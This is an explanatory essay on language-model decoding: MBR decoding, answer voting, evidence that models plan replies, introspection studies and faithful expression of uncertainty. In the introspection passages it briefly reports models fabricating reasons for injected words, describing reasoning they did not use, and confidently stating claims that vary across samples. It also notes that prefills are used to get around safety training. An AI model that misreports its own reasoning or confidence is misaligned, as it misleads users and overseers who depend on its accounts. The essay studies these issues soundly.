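| MBR with BLEURT, version 0.2 | 1.66 | −24.4 | 25.4 |

Only the two BLEURT versions made significantly fewer errors than beam search. With version 0.2, major terminology errors fell from 151 to 98 and major omissions from 18 to 7. The translations were also about 400,000 times less probable, with a log-probability of −24.4 compared with −11.5 for beam search. BLEU fell by 9 points even though professional raters saw an improvement, so anyone relying on BLEU alone would have concluded that the method had failed.

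With the other utility functions, MBR decoding mostly chose probable wordings. A text has a high average overlap with the samples if it uses the most common phrase at every point, and beam search tends to choose the same phrases. In German to English, MBR decoding with BLEURT again had the lowest error score, 0.27 against 0.35 for beam search, but the difference wasn't significant. The human translation scored worst there because it contained serious mistakes.

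With the larger model, professional raters preferred MBR decoding to beam search, by 4.67 to 4.47 out of 6. With a smaller model, they preferred beam search, by 4.31 to 3.55, although BLEURT rated the MBR translations higher. MBR decoding uses the model's samples to estimate what a good translation looks like, so it works badly when the samples are poor. The smaller model's result also shows the risk of judging a method by the metric it optimises, in this case BLEURT.

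Comparing samples with one another still protects against some errors. Freitag and colleagues tried two learned measures that rate a translation against the source sentence alone, which takes only 1,000 ratings instead of a million. Human raters gave the translations chosen with these measures scores of 4.05 and 3.44, worse than beam search. Some of the translations had nothing to do with the source sentence. In MBR decoding, a text unrelated to the other samples gets a low average even if a weakness in the utility function favors it.

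A million comparisons per sentence is too many for practical use. But comparing eight random samples was enough to beat beam search from English to German, and 13 from German to English, as scored by BLEURT itself. Comparing 1,000 candidates with five pseudo-references, which takes 5,000 comparisons, kept most of the gain.

### Biases that survive

MBR decoding avoids errors that few samples share, but it keeps any bias in the samples or the utility function. In *Understanding the Properties of Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding in Neural Machine Translation*, Müller and Sennrich (2021) tested MBR decoding for several known faults of beam search, one at a time.

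Length depended on the utility function. In German-to-French translation, human translations averaged 20.2 tokens and single samples 20.0. MBR decoding with BLEU averaged 19.6, about the same as beam search with length normalisation. A version of chrF that rewards covering everything in the reference averaged 20.9, and one that penalises extra material averaged 18.0. Müller and Sennrich tried scoring each pair of texts in both directions and combining the results, but the translations came out too short with every utility function.

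MBR decoding still produced too few rare words. It used common tokens too often, though less so than beam search, while unaltered samples used common and rare tokens about as often as the training data did. A rare word appears in few samples, so a text that contains it overlaps less with the others and MBR decoding is less likely to choose it.

MBR decoding performed best in a test of copying. Müller and Sennrich replaced some of the translations in the training data with copies of the source sentence. When about 10% of the examples were copies, beam search copied around half of the test sentences, while MBR decoding copied fewer than one in ten. A copy is one of the low-entropy distractors described earlier.

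By a rough calculation, minimum Bayes risk decoding starts to choose copies when they make up more than about 29% of the samples. Suppose two different good translations score 0.4 against each other on average, two copies score 1, and a copy scores 0 against a good translation. If copies make up a share s of the samples, a copy has an expected utility of s and a good translation has 0.4 × (1 − s). The two are equal when s is about 0.29. Müller and Sennrich found that the method had a large advantage over beam search when copies made up 5% to 25% of the training data.

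MBR decoding also produced fewer translations unrelated to the source when the test text came from a new field, such as legal text for a system trained on medical text. It scored higher than beam search in two of four unfamiliar fields. On ordinary test sentences, it came close to beam search but didn't beat it. All the utility functions tested were overlap measures, and Freitag and colleagues' results suggest that a learned one would have done better.

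### Voting over answers

Meanings are easy to compare when questions have short answers. Self-consistency samples several chains of reasoning from a model, extracts the final answer from each and returns the most frequent one. *Diversity Explains Inference Scaling Laws* (Kamigaito, Deguchi and colleagues, 2024) cites a proof that this is a form of MBR decoding. The utility function is 1 when two texts reach the same final answer and 0 otherwise, regardless of their reasoning.

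If nine of 20 chains end in "64", six end in "60" and the other five each end in a different answer, "64" wins with an average of 0.45, even without a majority. The chains' string probabilities don't matter, so a long, careful calculation counts as much as a short guess. Looking for the most frequent complete text would be useless because each chain is almost certainly unique.

Voting requires only a way to tell when two answers are the same, not a learned measure or a large table of comparisons. The extra computation goes into generating the chains, since 20 of them take about 20 times as many tokens as one. For open-ended replies, where the wording varies, voting requires a way to judge whether two texts mean the same thing. The grouping that Kuhn and colleagues used to measure uncertainty could serve as the utility function for this.

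On the bridge question, voting by verdict makes a modestly favored verdict almost certain to win when there are enough replies. A single sampled reply says "safe" 40% of the time, but "safe" is the most common verdict among five replies 32% of the time, among 25 replies 15%, and among 101 replies about 2%. As the number of replies grows, the probability that the vote returns the most probable verdict approaches 1. Self-consistency still estimates a mode, but of the answers rather than the texts.

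Whether this improves accuracy depends on how the errors are distributed. Suppose a model gets the right answer in 40% of its runs. A large vote is almost always right if no wrong answer comes up in more than 10% of runs, but almost always wrong if the same wrong answer comes up in the other 60%. In that second case, a single sample would be more accurate. In arithmetic, slips in different steps usually lead to different numbers, which favors voting, but a misreading of the question leads to the same wrong number each time. That seems to be why a vote would have failed on Wang and Zhou's question about the glasses.

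### What theory guarantees

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees for Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, put a limit on how far the method can fall short. They compare the text that MBR decoding picks from n samples with the text it would pick if it knew the true distribution of human replies. With probability at least 1 − δ, the loss in expected utility is at most

3√(log(1/δ)/n) + (36/n)√(d log d) + 2W

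Here d is the number of entries in the vector the utility function uses to represent each text. W is the Wasserstein distance between the model's distribution and the human one, which is the smallest average distance that probability must move between texts to turn one distribution into the other.

The terms that depend on n shrink as samples accumulate, eventually in proportion to 1/√n, so halving that part of the error takes four times as many samples. The number of possible texts doesn't appear in the formula, which helps explain why a few hundred samples can be useful even when that number is enormous. W doesn't shrink, so drawing more samples can't make up for a difference between the model's distribution and that of people, as the small translation model had already shown. An imperfect utility function adds another term that doesn't shrink with more samples.

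The numbers in the formula are too loose to help choose n. Utilities lie between 0 and 1, so a limit above 1 is uninformative. With vectors of 768 entries, a common size, and δ = 0.05, the limit falls below 1 only at about 2,900 samples, even with a perfect model. The proof also applies only if the utility function multiplies two vectors, one for each text. According to Ichihara and colleagues, several of the best measures for translation, such as COMET, don't work that way. They also conclude that MBR decoding tends to approach its optimum faster than MAP decoding in several cases.

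### Why the samples should differ

Kamigaito and colleagues explain the benefit of many samples differently. Each pseudo-reference gives its own estimate of how good a candidate is, and the decoder averages the estimates. The squared error of the average then splits exactly into two parts:

error of the average = average error of the single estimates − diversity

where diversity is the average squared distance of the single estimates from their mean. Suppose people would rate a translation at 0.7. If one pseudo-reference gives it 0.5 and another gives it 0.9, each estimate has a squared error of 0.04. The diversity is also 0.04, so the average is exactly right. If both give it 0.5, the single errors are the same, but the diversity is zero and the average is still wrong by 0.2.

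Drawing twenty nearly identical texts therefore adds little to drawing one. However, disagreement can't increase freely, because the two parts of the formula share a component. Pseudo-references that differ more from one another usually also contain worse estimates. When every estimate is nearly perfect, there is no diversity left to gain from. In the same framework, Kamigaito and colleagues prove that adding samples doesn't guarantee a better choice. Adding samples can't hurt if they are independent of one another given the right answer, but even then each new sample adds less than the one before.

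Raising the temperature is an easy way to get more varied samples, but it changes the distribution they represent. On the bridge question, "unsafe" kept its lead at every first-token temperature in the earlier table. In a closer case, the temperature setting might change which answer wins.

### Building an answer instead of picking one

MBR decoding has spread well beyond translation. Ichihara and colleagues list its use in summarising, simplifying text, captioning images and, in work from 2025, following general instructions. Each sample from a large language model takes a lot of computation, but the model can produce fairly good samples from the start, and results with smaller translation models suggest that MBR decoding needs them.

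Ordinary MBR decoding can return only a text that the model has already written. *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty* (January 2026) removes this limit for answers with a known structure. It turns each sampled reply into an object, such as a number or a set, and directly computes the object with the lowest expected loss. For many structures, computation grows only linearly with the number of samples. In the paper's experiments, the computed answers did better than those from other decoding methods, including MBR decoding over the raw texts.

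Suppose somebody asks a model how many tonnes a bridge can carry, and three samples say 2, 3 and 10. If the loss is the squared error, the best answer is the mean, 5, which is not one of the samples. If the loss is the absolute error, the best answer is the median, 3. A driver with a four-tonne van would conclude from the first answer that the van can cross, and from the second that it can't.

### Does MBR decoding recover what the model meant?

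The result of MBR decoding depends on how similarity between answers is scored, as well as on the model's probabilities. On the bridge question, the answer changed from "safe" to "unsafe" as c, the partial credit for a shared verdict, passed 0.51, and the model's probabilities don't determine what c should be. So although MBR can recover the verdict that most of the probability supports when the mode gives a different one, its result isn't simply the model's meaning with accidents of wording removed, even if that description seems apt here.

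The utility function can also account for how bad each mistake would be. If wrongly calling the bridge safe is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the best reply is a warning whenever the probability of "unsafe" exceeds 1/11, or about 9%. So if a model answered "safe" in 90 of 100 runs and "unsafe" in the other 10, this method would return a warning. That would be sensible for a bridge, but it would be odd to say that the warning was what the model meant.

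Even with a utility function that everyone accepts, agreement among samples is evidence about what the model tends to say, not about whether it is true. Independent witnesses who agree are probably right, because they are unlikely to make the same mistake by chance. Samples from one model share the same training and prompt, so they can repeat the same mistake. MBR decoding removes false claims that vary from run to run but keeps those that recur. If the answers all commit to a wrong verdict too early, as GPT-4's did on prime numbers, voting only selects that verdict more consistently.

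Minimum Bayes risk decoding tends to reject rare correct answers along with rare errors. If one sample in twenty mentions a crack that the others omit, its low average similarity to them makes it look like a hallucination. Müller and Sennrich's finding about rare words is a mild example, since the exact word for something is often less common than an approximate one. Choosing by string probability has the same weakness. A separate check, such as a calculator, a program's tests or a person inspecting the bridge, can show that a rare answer is correct.

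Specific replies are also at a disadvantage. Suppose a sample supports a candidate whenever the sample implies it. "No, it isn't" gets support from itself, "No, it's cracked" and both "Not" replies, a total of 0.45 even if "No, stay off" doesn't count because it is an order. "No, it's cracked" gets support only from itself, 0.15. The decoder gives the right advice but omits the reason. A learned utility function that rewards detail could reduce this effect, but a candidate would still score lower when its details differ from those in other samples.

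The winning reply also reflects many runs of the model. In four out of ten runs, the model began with "Yes" and ended by saying that the bridge was safe. Those runs lose the vote, but we can't tell from the vote whether the model was heading toward a different answer in any of them before it produced the first token.

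## Evidence that models settle what to say before they write it

A vote over finished replies doesn't show what happens before the first token. To explore that question, Bigelow and colleagues imagine someone telling a story who means to say "Billy woke up in a hotel" but says "hole" by mistake. The speaker probably wouldn't change the story to match, but a language model might, because "hole" is now part of the text it has to continue. One interpretation, Bigelow and colleagues suggest, is that people usually plan to some degree before they speak, while models decide what comes next as they go.

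The paper allows for exceptions on both sides. People sometimes improvise, as when they make up a story one sentence at a time, and a model with a hidden chain of thought can work out its answer before the visible reply starts. The contrast is a conjecture, since the paper reports no experiment on people. Forking tokens at unimportant words fit it, because a model that had already settled on an ending should reach that ending whether Billy wakes up "in a" or "in the".

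### What the prompt alone can settle

A model computes the first-token distribution for the bridge question before the decoder makes any random choice. Apart from rounding differences, the network's internal state at that point is therefore the same in runs that go on to output "Yes" and runs that output "No", so it can't contain an intention to answer "Yes" that is present only in the "Yes" runs.

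A model can settle an answer in advance only to the extent that its runs agree. The sampled replies gave the verdict "unsafe" in six runs out of ten, so no measurement of the network before the first token could do better than always predicting "unsafe", which is right 60% of the time.

Agreement doesn't prove there is a plan, though. A heavily weighted die lands on six nearly every time without containing anything that represents a six. To show planning, researchers have to find something in the network that represents the later content, then show that changing it also changes the words leading up to that content.

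### Topics chosen before the first word

In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) measured how often replies to the same open-ended prompt share a topic. They sampled 50 replies to each of eight prompts at temperature 1, from both the base and post-trained versions of Llama-3.1-70B. One prompt was "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", and the others asked for a sport, a chemical element, an art form, a technology, a historical figure, a philosopher and an invention. For all eight prompts, the post-trained model's most common topic made up a larger share of its replies than the base model's did, and its replies covered fewer topics overall.

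G. and Lindsey describe this as a commitment to a topic before the first token. To test whether the commitment affects later text, they prefilled the reply with an opening about another topic. For food, the prefill was "Haggis is", which the model had written at temperature 0 when asked to describe haggis. They then averaged the entropy of tokens 6 to 300 over ten continuations per condition. In every domain, the post-trained model's entropy was higher when the prefill followed the vague prompt than when it followed the matching specific one. The base model showed the reverse, perhaps because the prefill narrowed a wide range of options.

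We would expect this result if a stored choice of some other food conflicted with the new opening. But a request to describe haggis also gives more information about what should follow, and "Haggis is" is an abrupt way to begin answering "Think of a food". Testing a similarly abrupt opening about the model's favorite food would help separate the effect of the topic from that of the wording.

### Editing the stored prompt

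G. and Lindsey also told the model there was a 50% chance that researchers had written the start of its reply, and asked it to judge whether they had. They then edited the model's record of the prompt to test what that judgment depends on.

For every token it processes, the network stores vectors called keys and values, which attention uses when processing later tokens. G. and Lindsey replaced the vectors for the user's prompt with those from the paired prompt and left the reply unchanged. In one version of the swap, the model had freely answered "Think of a food" and correctly reported no prefill. After the researchers swapped in the vectors from "Describe haggis", it falsely reported a prefill. They induced such false reports in all eight domains, though the best time to make the swap varied. Swapping from the first generated token onwards worked in five of the eight.

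The reverse experiment removed correct reports. It used five domains in which the model reported a short prefill with a probability between 0.56 and 0.99. Swapping in the vectors from the matching prompt lowered that probability to 0.16 for chemical elements and below 0.01 for the other four domains. The swap worked even after the model had finished answering, so the comparison seems to happen only when the model starts to analyse its reply.

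G. and Lindsey conclude that the model stores its intention at the tokens of the user's prompt and later checks the reply against it. But the vectors from "Describe haggis" carry the request itself, so after the swap a reply about pizza no longer answers the question. The model could notice that mismatch without having planned a reply, which is a simpler explanation for part of the result. The reports before the swap are harder to explain this way, because haggis is a good answer to "Think of a food", yet the model usually reported the prefill. It seems to have used something other than the fit between question and answer, such as how improbable haggis was or how odd the opening sounded.

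### How much is left for the decoder to choose

The median entropy of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct's next-token distributions was 0.02 when it processed its own chat replies and 1.74 when it processed ordinary web text, equivalent to about 1.02 and 5.7 equally probable options. At an entropy of 0.02, the top token has a probability of at least 99.7%. So at half or more of the positions in its own replies, greedy search and sampling at temperature 1 would nearly always choose the same token, and nucleus sampling with p = 0.95 would keep only the top token.

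Even if the top token had a probability of 0.997 at each of 300 positions, a sampled reply would match the greedy one in full only 41% of the time. In real replies, half of the positions are less certain than that, so two samples will usually differ somewhere. But the decoder can make a difference at only a few positions, which makes each of them matter more.

A low median entropy also doesn't mean the answer is settled. In a 300-token reply, a model could give "No" and "Yes" equal probability at the first token, then put nearly all the probability on a single token at each of the other 299 positions. The median entropy would be close to zero, but the answer would depend on chance.

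The gap between 0.02 and 1.74 overstates the effect of post-training, because human writing is harder for any model to predict. G. and Lindsey therefore compared five post-trained models on replies to the same 20 prompts. Each model had a lower average entropy on its own replies than on any other model's. In a comparison across sizes, this difference was close to zero at about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 at about 70 billion. The base version of Llama-3.1-70B showed almost no difference. In OLMo-3 32B, the difference first appeared after training on example replies, but only for text in the assistant's turn. Later training extended it to other text.

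Part of the cause seems to be how surprising each token is. The surprise S of a token is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave it. G. and Lindsey took a fixed text, added one token from a chosen rank and measured the entropy before and after, H and H′. The results roughly followed a straight line:

(H′ − H) / H ≈ a × (S − H) / H + β

A token more surprising than expected tends to raise the entropy of the next distribution. On the bridge question, the expected surprise, H, is 1.01, and the actual surprise is 0.80 for "No", 0.92 for "Yes" and 1.90 for "Not". By this rule, "Not" would be the most likely to leave the model less certain. The constant β was near zero for web text but strongly negative in chat format, so the model grows more certain during a chat reply even when the tokens are as surprising as expected. Shifting the network's internal representation of surprise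 also moved the entropy in the predicted direction, which suggests that surprise is a cause of the change in entropy.

The decoding strategy affects how settled the rest of a text becomes. When the base model continued web text at a low temperature, the entropy of its predictions fell as the text went on. At temperature 1 the entropy stayed roughly flat, and at a high temperature it rose.

G. and Lindsey list several limits. Some experiments used only Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, and even the models in their comparisons were well behind the best available. The prompts were simple, and none of the tests covered agents, whose input mixes their own text with files and tool output. How a model recognises its own text remains unclear. They also warn that a model doesn't behave naturally after a prefill, which complicates other studies that use them, including Yang and colleagues' tests of recovery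 from wrong reasoning.

### Reading a reply before it exists

If a model represents its reply in advance, researchers should be able to read some of the reply's properties from its internal state. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, using the base and post-trained versions of four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They recorded each model's internal state after it had read a prompt, then had it write a reply with greedy search. They then trained probes, which are very small neural networks, to predict a property of the reply from the recorded state.

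They chose six properties that the first token doesn't reveal:

- the length of the reply
- the number of reasoning steps
- the animal that appears in a story
- the option chosen after an explanation
- whether the chosen answer is correct
- whether the model's stance on a statement matches the facts

The probes predicted all six better than chance, even on prompts from a different dataset, though less accurately there. Length and the number of steps were easier to predict for post-trained models than for base models. For the animal and for correctness, the researchers also applied the probes at later points in the reply. Accuracy was high at the start, fell in the middle and rose again towards the end.

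A probe can predict features of a reply even if the model hasn't planned it, because a detailed representation of the prompt already contains clues about the reply. For example, a request for 50 examples calls for a long reply, and a hard question is likely to get a wrong answer. Predicting the animal in a story is better evidence of planning, because the prompt doesn't name one, though the rest of the story may still favor a particular animal. Greedy search also makes prediction easier by giving each prompt only one possible reply. A probe shows only that information is present, so testing whether the model uses it when writing requires an intervention.

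### Rhymes chosen ahead

Rhyme allows such an intervention because the last word of a line has to fit both the previous line and the words before it. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which researchers at the AI company Anthropic published in the Transformer Circuits Thread in 2025, examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes couplets. After a line ending in "grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". According to Anthropic's summary for general readers, the researchers had guessed that the model wrote such lines word by word without much forethought.

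The researchers looked for features, which are patterns of activity that correspond to concepts. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. The "rabbit" features also strengthened features for comparisons, which led to the word "like". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model used different connecting words that suited "habit".

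They then injected features for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 randomly chosen poems, and the line ended with the injected word in 70% of cases. After a line about moonlight ending in "light", the model wrote about the path of "a lone white rabbit", which doesn't rhyme. One line they list as a success ends in "hare", which suggests that the features represent a meaning more than a particular word.

*What's the plan?* (2026) confirms part of this in other models, reporting signs of planning in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Adding a vector to a model's internal state, a technique called steering, changed the rhyme the model later used. In a second task, steering changed the answer to a question.

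Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, found less evidence that models depend on such plans. In Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models, they could read the coming rhyme from the internal state at the end of the first line, and the signal was stronger in larger models. They then used activation patching, which replaces internal states with states from another run, to test whether the models relied on that signal. They found that only Gemma-3-27B did. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the steering results, because a model may respond to a strong signal that researchers add without relying on the weaker one that forms on its own.

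*(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* counts a model as planning only if it has a representation that helps cause both the planned word and the earlier words that prepare for it. Some models meet this standard in simple cases. For example, a feature for "accountant" makes the model write "an" instead of "a" beforehand, and removing such features changes the output. When writing couplets, models often identified a rhyme early, but even large ones "seldom plan far ahead". These results are good evidence of planning over a few words and mixed evidence over a line of verse, but little evidence either way about whole replies.

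### Words the model didn't choose

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tests whether a model can use its earlier internal state to recognise a word it didn't choose. Lindsey showed Claude Opus 4.1 a sentence and asked for the word that came to mind, but prefilled the model's answer with a random word, such as "bread". In the next turn, he asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually replied, correctly, that the word was an accident.

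Lindsey then repeated the conversation, but added a vector for "bread" to the model's internal state as it processed the sentence, before it reached the prefilled word. He had obtained the vector by recording the model's activity just before it answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracting its average activity for other words. The model now often accepted "bread" as intended, and sometimes made up a reason for having thought of it.

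He ran the test on 50 random sentence-word pairs and had another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judge whether each reply called the word an accident. Replies did so significantly less often when the injected concept matched the prefilled word. As controls, he injected the concept of an unrelated word, or injected the matching concept after the prefill instead of before it. The late injection had no similar effect, so the model's answer seems to depend on its internal state before the word appeared.

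The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4, and weaker in most of the other Claude models Lindsey tested. It occurred only in a limited range of layers, slightly past the middle of the network in Opus 4.1. Lindsey suggests that attention heads compare the word in the reply with the model's earlier prediction. This check could help a post-trained model because people sometimes use prefills to get around its safety training.

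However, the injection may have changed how the model represented the sentence rather than created an intention, so that "bread" later seemed a natural response to the sentence. Lindsey checked that the model could still copy the sentence, which makes it less likely that the injection simply overwrote the text, but he accepts that a model could draw on anything between the raw input and a finished prediction. Injection also puts a model in a state that never occurs in normal use, and he tried few prompts.

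Random words are also an extreme case, because a decoder would almost never select "bread" after an unrelated sentence. The experiment doesn't show whether a model would also call a sampled word an accident if that word had a probability of 0.15, as "Not" does on the bridge question.

### Can models report their own predictions?

If models could inspect their predictions in general, asking them would be an easy way to find out what they were about to say. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, found no sign of this in 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters. They gave each model the start of a text and two possible next words, and measured its actual preference from the probabilities:

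Δ = log p(word 1 | text) − log p(word 2 | text)

On the bridge question, Δ for "No" against "Yes" is log(0.45/0.40), or about 0.12. They also asked the model which continuation was better and compared its stated preference with the measured one.

A match between a model's statements and its own probabilities isn't enough to show introspection, because any competent model can guess which word fits a text. Song and colleagues therefore checked whether a model's statements matched its own probabilities better than they matched those of a near-twin, such as the same model trained from a different random starting point. Similar models predicted one another well, and a model was no better at predicting itself than at predicting a near-twin. A separate test on grammar had the same result.

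The word test had a limited ability to show a difference, because nearly all the models chose correctly on news and Wikipedia text and chose close to randomly on nonsense text. Song and colleagues also note that a larger, closed model might succeed where these failed.

*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite result for newer models. In one task, a model had to name the first to tenth word of the reply it would give to a prompt, without reasoning beforehand. GPT-4o was right 55.8% of the time and Llama 3.3 70B 60.4%. Across all tasks, models predicted their own behavior better than other models did (p = 0.021). But the comparison averaged over several other models instead of using a nearly identical one, so the advantage could come from the similarity effect that Song and colleagues had controlled for.

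In another test, Naphade and colleagues had GPT-5.2 reason at length about a moral dilemma and then choose between two actions. Without reasoning, the model came closer to that choice when asked to predict it than when asked to solve the dilemma. They conclude that the model has access to its decision in advance, but the request for a prediction may also have prompted a more careful answer.

A model's explanation of how it reached an answer can be wrong even when the answer is right. Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by estimating the sum and working out its last digit in parallel. When asked how it got the answer, it described the standard school method of carrying the one. When Dong and colleagues asked models to estimate the length of their upcoming replies, most did poorly, although a probe could predict the length from the same models' internal states.

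Lindsey's positive result is compatible with these failures. Checking whether a word fits an earlier prediction is a much narrower task than describing that prediction, and he suggests that models have several separate, specialised mechanisms rather than a general ability to observe their own activity. He also found these mechanisms unreliable, as in another experiment where Opus 4.1 detected and named an injected concept only about 20% of the time.

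### What "intention" can mean without a mind

Lindsey uses "intentions" for the model's predictions of what the assistant will say next, since the decoder draws the reply from those predictions. In this sense, the intention before the bridge reply is the first-token distribution. It gives "Yes" a probability of 0.40 and "No" a probability of 0.45, so either word is consistent with that intention. A prefilled "bread" conflicts with it because the model gave that word almost no probability.

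The strict definition of planning supports a stronger sense of intention, in which a model intends a word if it represents that word in advance and the representation helps produce both the word and the text leading up to it. Intention in this sense does not require consciousness, and researchers can test for it by removing the representation and checking whether the output changes.

A decoder can override this kind of plan. Suppose a model represents "accountant" before writing the article, and gives "an" a probability of 0.9 and "a" 0.1. One sample in ten draws "a", after which "accountant" would be ungrammatical, so the model might write "a lawyer" instead, changing the person's profession. This is the same kind of accident as "hole" for "hotel", except that the model changes what it writes next to fit the sampled word.

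On the bridge question, the model has only a preference, 0.60 to 0.40, so "Yes, it is" does not misrepresent a settled answer. If post-training had raised the probability of "unsafe" to 0.98, one sampled reply in 50 would still say that the bridge was safe. That reply would differ from what the model nearly always says, and a vote or greedy search would usually correct it.

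## When the chosen text misrepresents the model

A reply that appears once in 50 runs misrepresents what the model nearly always says, but most cases are less clear. Whether a reply misrepresents a model depends on what we think the model "most strongly intended". That could be any of four things:

- its most probable text
- its most probable meaning, counting every wording
- a plan that formed in the network before the words did
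- the answer that the network's internal states mark as correct

### The bridge question under each reading

The most probable text is "Yes, it is", with a probability of 0.36, but the most probable verdict is "unsafe", with a total probability of 0.60 across different wordings. Decoders differ in how often they return that text and how often they return an "unsafe" verdict.

| Decoder | Returns "Yes, it is" | Returns an "unsafe" reply |
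|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | 0% | 100% |
| Beam search, width 2 | 100% | 0% |
| Unaltered sampling | 36% | 60% |
| Nucleus sampling, p = 0.8 | 47% | 53% |
| Sampling with whole texts squared | 62% | 38% |
| MBR decoding by verdict, many samples | 0% | 100% |

No reply can match both the model's most probable text and its most probable verdict, because that text gives the less probable verdict. If we compare replies with the most probable text, greedy search and MBR decoding always misrepresent the model, and unaltered sampling does so in 64% of runs. If we compare them with the most probable verdict, beam search always misrepresents it, and unaltered sampling does so in 40% of runs. The conflict disappears if we use the stricter grouping by mutual implication, because "Yes, it is" then has the most probable meaning as well.

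The example specifies only probabilities, and different networks can produce the same probabilities, so we can't use it to infer plans or internal states. One network might represent "cracked" before it writes anything and assign "No" a higher probability because that answer leads to "cracked". Another might compute each token without representing later words. A third might contain a state that separates true claims about the bridge from false ones, but not use it when writing. All three could give "No" a probability of 0.45. Distinguishing them requires measurements inside the network, like those that researchers used to look for planned rhymes.

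### An unlikely draw

Unaltered sampling represents the model accurately over many runs, but a single sample may be far from typical. A reader can't tell from the reply "Yes, for now" that it was a one-in-25 draw.

Farquhar and colleagues use the word "confabulation" for claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that another random seed could have produced a different claim. When asked for the target of the drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gave the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes G12D. When asked what the protein STARD10 does, Llama 2 Chat 70B linked it to the cell's skeleton in one sample, to genetic recombination in another and to fat metabolism in a third. Each answer was fluent and specific, and could pass for settled knowledge.

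Greedy search can also hide a close alternative, even though it makes no random draws. *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a model names Seattle as the capital of Washington state while giving the correct answer, Olympia, a high probability. On general-knowledge questions, Llama-3-8B's top token matched the correct answer 17.2% of the time, and one of its top five did so 57.9% of the time. The matching rule was lenient, since a token needed to share only three consecutive characters with the answer. Changing the decoder also recovered far fewer correct answers than these figures suggest. When Tao and colleagues stopped the models from answering "unsure", Llama-3-8B's score on questions about well-known subjects rose from 9.8% to 13.6%, and Llama-3-70B's rose from 11.2% to 23.0%.

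### A confident sentence from a divided distribution

A reply can warn its reader that other runs might disagree. "It's probably unsafe, but I'm not sure" conveys something about the replies that the decoder didn't choose. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, tested whether models give such warnings when they should. They put factual questions to five OpenAI and Google models and measured two things about each greedy answer. Decisiveness is how probable a reader would think the claim is, going by its wording alone. Confidence is the share of 20 resampled answers that don't contradict it. For an answer with one claim,

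faithfulness = 1 − |decisiveness − confidence|

On the bridge question, "Yes, it is" has a decisiveness of about 1 and a confidence of 0.40, so its faithfulness is 0.40. "No, it isn't" scores 0.60. A warning that readers would judge 60% likely to be true would score 1.

Yona and colleagues averaged the scores so that every level of confidence counted equally, which gives a model that always sounds certain a score of 0.5. With an ordinary prompt, the models scored between 0.52 and 0.57 because none of them hedged. Yet on the harder of the two question sets, the highest average confidence was only 0.8.

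Asking the models to hedge when uncertain helped a little. Gemini Ultra scored highest, at 0.70, but its score fell to 0.53 when the prompt also included examples of good hedging. The models often hedged answers that they gave consistently and firmly stated answers that varied between samples. This weak correlation between hedging and consistency is better evidence of the mismatch than the average scores are, because a model that gave every claim a decisiveness of 0.5 would score 0.75, higher than any model in the study, although its hedges would carry no information.

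*MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to 16 models and ten datasets. Average scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54 without a request to hedge, and from 0.50 to 0.62 with the best simple prompt for each dataset. Prompts that told models to reflect on their own confidence improved faithfulness by up to 61%. However, the study estimated confidence from answers generated by a beam search of width 20, which returns each text only once, no matter how probable it is. A beam wide enough to return all seven bridge replies would give a confidence in "unsafe" of 5/7, or 0.71, instead of 0.60.

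Another approach, taken by Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, is to add suitable hedges to a model's own sampled answers and then train the model on them. They aim to change the wording without changing how often the model gives each answer. On the bridge question, such a model would still answer "safe" in four runs out of ten, but whoever received that answer would also learn that it was doubtful.

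Reasoning models can have the opposite problem, sounding less confident than their token probabilities suggest. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) compared two small models with versions trained on long reasoning texts. On graduate-level questions, the decisiveness of Llama-3.1-8B's writing fell from 0.80 to 0.46 after this training, while a confidence measure based on token probabilities rose slightly, from 0.74 to 0.79. For Qwen2.5-7B, decisiveness fell from 0.96 to 0.58 and confidence only from 0.91 to 0.82. The trained models wrote more hesitation and self-correction, but these phrases were poor predictors of how uncertain the model was about the next tokens. Prompts that had helped ordinary models match their hedging to their confidence made almost no difference to reasoning models.

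### Semantic entropy

The confidence score above applies to one claim. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues illustrated with the capital of France, measures how divided a model's replies are as a whole. It is the entropy over groups of replies that share a meaning:

SE = −Σ P(c) log P(c)

where P(c) is the total probability of the texts in group c. For the bridge question, grouping by verdict gives

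SE = −(0.60 × log 0.60 + 0.40 × log 0.40) = 0.31 + 0.37 ≈ 0.67

The result depends on the grouping:

| Grouping | Probabilities of the groups | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Every text separate | 0.36, 0.15, 0.15, 0.15, 0.075, 0.075, 0.04 | 1.74 |
| Replies that imply each other | 0.36, 0.30, 0.15, 0.15, 0.04 | 1.43 |
| Same verdict | 0.60, 0.40 | 0.67 |

Of the original 1.74, differences in phrasing and detail account for 1.07. The remaining 0.67 is disagreement about whether to cross.

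In Kuhn and colleagues' version, a small separate model classifies whether two answers imply each other. It is given the question along with each answer, since "Paris" alone isn't a complete statement. Its classifications agreed with human labels 92.7% of the time on one dataset and 95.5% on another. Grouping can still go wrong, as in one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, where a model dated the launch of a television service to "1998" in one sample and "1 October 1998" in others. The method treated these as different meanings and wrongly flagged a confabulation.

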